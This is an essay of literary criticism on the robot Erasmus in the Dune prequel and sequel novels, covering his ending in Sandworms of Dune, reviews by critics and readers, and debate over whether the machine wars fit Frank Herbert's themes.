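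The reviewer may well be right about Anna, since Gilbertus also began as an experiment. But Erasmus still thinks of people as experiments after losing Gilbertus. His human subjects were safe only while he liked them, and he had killed a woman because she was not Serena. Another reader on Goodreads still found him "always creepy" in this last volume of the trilogy. Anna seems to be a second exception, made for someone close to him, and losing Gilbertus does not seem to have made him generally reluctant to use people.

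## How his story ends and what critics and readers say

In *Sandworms of Dune*, set some 15,000 years after the Jihad, Erasmus disguises himself as an old woman called Marty. Omnius, which also survived the war, plays her husband, Daniel. They are hunting the *Ithaca*, a ship carrying Duncan Idaho, a swordmaster from the original *Dune*. Idaho has died many times and come back as a ghola, a clone who can recover the original person's memories. Omnius believes that someone on board is a Kwisatz Haderach, a superhuman who can see the future, and that it needs one to complete its conquest of humanity.

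Erasmus has continued his research and, according to the Kirkus review of *Sandworms of Dune* (2007), has consumed thousands of human life histories to try to understand the species. He and Omnius have created millions of Face Dancers, engineered shapeshifters who can imitate other people, and put them in important positions on the human worlds. The machines are also spreading a plague, as they did in the Jihad.

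The machines capture the *Ithaca* and bring it to their capital, Synchrony, where two gholas of Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*, have to fight each other. The winner takes a concentrated dose of spice, a drug that can give visions of the future, and falls into a coma. Then the Oracle of Time, once a human inventor called Norma Cenva, appears and carries every part of Omnius off to another dimension for good. Duncan turns out to be the Kwisatz Haderach. Erasmus, whom Omnius had once tolerated as a curiosity, explains that he, not Omnius, was the mastermind who rebuilt the machine empire.

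Khrone, the leader of the Face Dancers, sees that both sides are badly weakened and declares that the universe belongs to his people. This amuses Erasmus, because the Face Dancers have a fail-safe built into them. He flips a mental switch and kills Khrone and his companions, and then every enhanced Face Dancer in the universe. Iblis Ginjo's revolt on Earth had gone much further than Erasmus expected, and what he learned about rebellion was mainly to have a way to kill all the rebels at once. This time he was ready for his servants to turn on him.

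Erasmus then offers Duncan a choice between destruction for one side and recovery for both. Duncan chooses recovery, and the two merge their minds, which gives Duncan all of Erasmus's knowledge and the codes that run the Synchronized Worlds. Erasmus has little left for himself, but he still wants to learn everything about being human, so he asks Duncan to help him die. Duncan shuts down Erasmus, who is in Marty's form, and shares with him many of the deaths Duncan remembers. A version of Erasmus lives on in Duncan's mind.

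### What he learns by dying

Erasmus had written long before that it is a delusion to think one can understand life without death. Until now, he had only observed other people's deaths. He could study the chef's face and taste his blood, but he couldn't find out what dying was like for the chef. Duncan can share that kind of knowledge with him, and does so because Erasmus asks. Duncan also has less reason than the captives on Corrin to hide his thoughts, since he has already let Erasmus into his mind.

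Shared experience gives Erasmus something that the experiments could not. But Duncan is an odd person to learn about death from, because he has always come back, and most people fear death partly because they don't expect to. Erasmus also has some protection against death, since the version of him in Duncan's mind resembles a machine's backup. If that version is only a copy, though, the robot who asked to die is gone, and he accepted that to learn what death was like.

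The merger comes too late to show whether sharing a human life would have made Erasmus kinder. He had already consumed thousands of life histories and still helped to wage the war, which is not an encouraging sign. Perhaps he treated them as data, which could be very different from remembering a death as Duncan does. But he had also killed the Face Dancers shortly before the merger, and their deaths don't seem to have interested him.

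### Whether he deserves the peace

Many readers found the reconciliation unconvincing. Drew (2011), reviewing *Sandworms of Dune* on Goodreads, complained that the machines slaughter trillions of people and then Erasmus "cuts a deal with Duncan basically over a handshake". The reviewer at Sketches of Time, a reader's blog, also compared the agreement to a handshake, and objected that nobody argues about the merits of artificial intelligence before agreeing to live with it. Another Goodreads reader asked in July 2008 what the machines' sentience consists of. This reader wrote that the machines seem to imitate emotions without understanding them, and that the novel gives no reason why humans should suddenly value them as equals.

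Bormgans (2016), a reviewer who disliked the novel enough to think of burning it, still found an argument in the ending. Electricity runs through human nerves, so people are robots made of flesh, and a self-conscious robot is morally no different from them. This may be a good reason not to exterminate the machines, but it is a poor reason to forgive Erasmus, because a human who had done what he did would be a mass murderer. Unlike most mass murderers, Erasmus chooses how he dies and has a sympathetic companion to help him through it.

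The peace is reasonable as a truce. Both sides are exhausted, a second wave of machine ships is on its way to the human worlds, and Duncan can stop the killing at once. People sometimes have to make peace with enemies they would rather put on trial, and they are often right to do it. The ending is much less convincing as a friendship, and Duncan settles the terms alone, on behalf of everyone the machines have been trying to kill.

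Some readers liked the ending anyway. Markus (2015) called it the biggest cliché ending in any fictional series but meant this as praise, because he thought the story needed a cliché after fifteen thousand years of shocks and horrors. The reviewer for At Boundary's Edge thought the book was contrived and its conclusions too neat, but found the final outcome satisfying and probably the best that readers could expect.

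### Daniel and Marty before the sequels

Other readers object to Erasmus being in this story at all. Frank Herbert created Daniel and Marty, whom Duncan sees in visions in *Chapterhouse: Dune*, the last novel Herbert finished in the series. The book ends with the two of them talking alone. In *Email Interview with Kevin J. Anderson*, SC (2007) passed on a fan's question that quotes this conversation. Daniel says the Tleilaxu Masters have "such a hard time accepting that Face Dancers can be independent of them". The Tleilaxu are the later form of Rekur Van's people, and they made the Face Dancers. Marty answers that this was a natural consequence, since the Masters gave Face Dancers the power to absorb other people's memories. As the fan points out, Duncan isn't watching then, so Daniel and Marty have no obvious reason to pretend. The post includes no reply from Anderson.

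Part of this conversation fits the sequels. Marty's remark about absorbing memories suits Erasmus quite well, since he has consumed many lives. But the Tleilaxu did not make him, and it is hard to see why he would talk in private as if they had.

Brian Herbert and Anderson answer such doubts by saying they followed Frank Herbert's own plan for a seventh book. In Dune 7 Blog's *Conspiracy Theories* (2005), Anderson wrote that Frank Herbert had left a detailed outline and more than a thousand pages of other material. He posted a picture of two diskettes that he said were labelled in Frank Herbert's handwriting, and added that several editors had read the outline. He compared people who still doubted its existence to people who track Elvis sightings. In The Verge's *The authors of Navigators of Dune on building an epic, lasting world* (2016), Brian Herbert said they had combed through the notes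 to stay true to his father's vision.

Brian Herbert and Anderson have given varying descriptions of the outline, and D Pope (2010) collected ten years of them in *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*, a thread on a forum hostile to the new books. Anderson often called the outline full and complete. But in a 2006 audiobook interview, Brian Herbert said it was two and a half or three pages long, and more "clues" than a roadmap. He later told Dragon Page (2009) that it was a 30-page outline, and in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018) he described around 30 pages of notes. He may have been counting different papers each time.

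Even if an outline exists, it may not mention Omnius or Erasmus. Anderson's 2005 post, written before the sequels came out, names neither. A fan quoted in *Dune notes*, an undated collection on Gwern.net, thinks the machine enemy can be explained without Frank Herbert's plans, because it is one of the most worn-out ideas in science fiction. Frank Herbert's grandson Byron Merritt, however, said in 2004 that he had seen the papers and that the basic history of the machine wars came straight from them. According to SC's post, the authors have also said that the notes trace the old couple's origins to the Jihad.

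At a bookshop in August 2006, somebody asked Brian Herbert whether the resolution was his and Kevin J. Anderson's or his father's. *Shaun Farrell interviews Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson* (Farrell, 2006) reports that he paused for so long that Anderson teased him, and then said it was "a combination". He explained that Frank Herbert had laid out a structure, and that he and Anderson had added new characters and storylines that led up to the finale.

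Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson probably added Erasmus, at least in the form readers know. Frank Herbert may have meant to bring back something from the Jihad, but an outline of three pages, or even thirty, probably didn't have much room for Erasmus's villas, robes and human ward, Gilbertus. The existence of an outline therefore can't settle whether Erasmus belongs in the ending.

### "Other men with machines"

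The related complaint about theme is stronger, because it rests on novels that anyone can read. In *Dune*, a member of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, tells Paul that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." In a later novel, the emperor Leto II, who has inherited his ancestors' memories, says the Jihad was aimed at "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". *Dune notes* cites these and similar passages to argue that the Jihad was not a war against robots bent on extermination. In one, a preacher of the Jihad insists that humans must set their own guidelines, which would be an unlikely message for people facing slaughter.

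Frank Herbert was also sceptical of machine rebellion outside his fiction. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, his book about home computers, he called the fear that computer intelligence would one day win out over human intelligence a scare story. He wrote that it "makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen".

Some readers think Erasmus and Omnius change what the series is about. Krell75 (2025) argued that the original series was "always and only" about people against the weaknesses of people. On this reading, Daniel and Marty were Face Dancers who had evolved beyond their masters but were still human, so turning them into robots undermined that theme. Drew thought the Jihad had been a revolt against complacency and dependence, and that the sequels reduced it to a fight with killer robots.

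The defenders have some good evidence too. In the glossary to *Dune*, Frank Herbert calls the Jihad a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", so his universe did once contain beings roughly like Erasmus. In *God Emperor of Dune*, Siona has a vision of machines hunting the last humans, who cower in burrows and cannot escape. So Frank Herbert did imagine machines wiping out humanity, though in a possible future and not in the Jihad. Brian Herbert told the Science Fiction Book Club that "beware of thinking machines" was one of his father's big messages. Another was not to trust political leaders, and the line about "other men with machines" combines the two.

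The prequels still partly follow that line. The Titans, who used machines to conquer the old empire before Omnius existed, are the sort of people it describes. Their story keeps Frank Herbert's warning and adds that the new masters may lose control too.

Erasmus weakens Frank Herbert's warning in one way, because he is such an enjoyable villain that readers can blame him for the slave pens and forget how humans ended up there. But he also introduces a different danger, that a machine may find people fascinating and do terrible things to them for that reason. Frank Herbert's warning barely covers this, because the machines in it are only tools.

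Erasmus also fits another of Frank Herbert's interests. Ten years before the first Jihad novel, DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, described a "search for humanness" as the last great effect of the Jihad. The Bene Gesserit conduct much of this search. They breed people for desirable traits, and they test Paul by making him endure terrible pain with a poisoned needle at his neck, to "sift people to find the humans". Erasmus's search for the essence of humanity is much the same, but his methods are cruder and he has less idea what he is looking for.

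The end of *Sandworms of Dune* is the hardest part to square with Frank Herbert's warning, more because of Duncan than Erasmus. When Erasmus hands over his codes, Duncan gains control of the entire machine empire. He then sends machines to help people, and on the planet Qelso he offers them to hold back a spreading desert. He means well, but he is now a man with machines, and everyone else has to hope that he continues to mean well. Frank Herbert wrote several novels about why good intentions are not enough. Drew complains that Duncan considers the danger of being corrupted by his power and simply decides not to let it happen.

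### Reviews of the books and of the robot

Professional critics disagreed about *Sandworms of Dune* and said little about Erasmus. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (2007) thought Herbert and Anderson had failed at a steep challenge, counting at least four rescues out of nowhere in the climax, followed by "sheer fairy tale optimism". The reviewer found real depth in only two minor characters, neither of them Erasmus. In Library Journal, Jackie Cassada praised the book for resolving the storylines of *Chapterhouse: Dune* and highly recommended it for all science fiction collections. The Kirkus reviewer called it "Dune lite" and thought the characters bland, but enjoyed it as a page-turner. That reviewer also called Erasmus Omnius's "independent-minded sidekick", which understates his role as the empire's secret mastermind, perhaps to avoid spoiling the ending.

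Pauline Finch, reviewing *Sandworms of Dune* for Bookreporter (2011), liked the novel and observed that its machines are driven by traits they learned from humanity, including vengeance and curiosity. Finch doesn't mention Erasmus, but curiosity describes him well. Ordinary readers have also been fairly generous, with about three in five of the nearly 18,000 ratings on Goodreads giving the book four or five stars. These ratings probably flatter it, since people who disliked the seven earlier volumes were less likely to read this one.

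HBO's *Dune: Prophecy* also brings the prequels to television, drawing on *Sisterhood of Dune*. Erasmus is in that novel, but he won't necessarily appear in the series. In *The Future of Dune Lies in the Past*, Britt describes the series as based on whole books but equally its own thing.

Readers who discuss Erasmus are often kinder to him than to the books. On Goodreads' page for *The Butlerian Jihad*, a reader in October 2011 called the novel a guilty pleasure with mostly two-dimensional characters, but thought Erasmus was easily the most fascinating and fully developed character in the series. Lyn (2022) complained that parts of the same novel didn't fit together, but called Erasmus the "SHOW STEALER" and compared him to Klytus, the masked villain of the 1980 film *Flash Gordon*. These readers seem to enjoy Erasmus as the best thing in a space opera, but that doesn't mean they think he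 belongs in Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

Erasmus's critics find him silly or underdeveloped. Matthew Williams (2024) couldn't accept that a bet between two machines would set off the rebellion, and dismissed Erasmus's attempts to understand emotion and creativity, saying he can't because he's a robot. That dismissal is too quick, as Erasmus's handling of Rekur Van shows. Bradley (2017) was more careful, enjoying most of *Sandworms of Dune* and having no trouble with Duncan's powers, but writing, "My issue is Erasmus." Bradley thought Erasmus should have become more complex after 15,000 years, and found his twist at the end too Machiavellian to be convincing.

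Bradley has a point, because Erasmus has had more time to study people than anyone else in the series, yet for most of *Sandworms of Dune* he is still helping Omnius attack them. His interest in death hasn't changed since the dinner on Corrin either. Readers might believe in his offer of peace if they had watched him change his mind about humans. He is still enjoyable to read about. In February 2025 a Romanian reader, Ancuta, found him fascinating for his cruelty, his way of thinking and his impossible ambitions, and looked forward to "studying" him in the next volumes.
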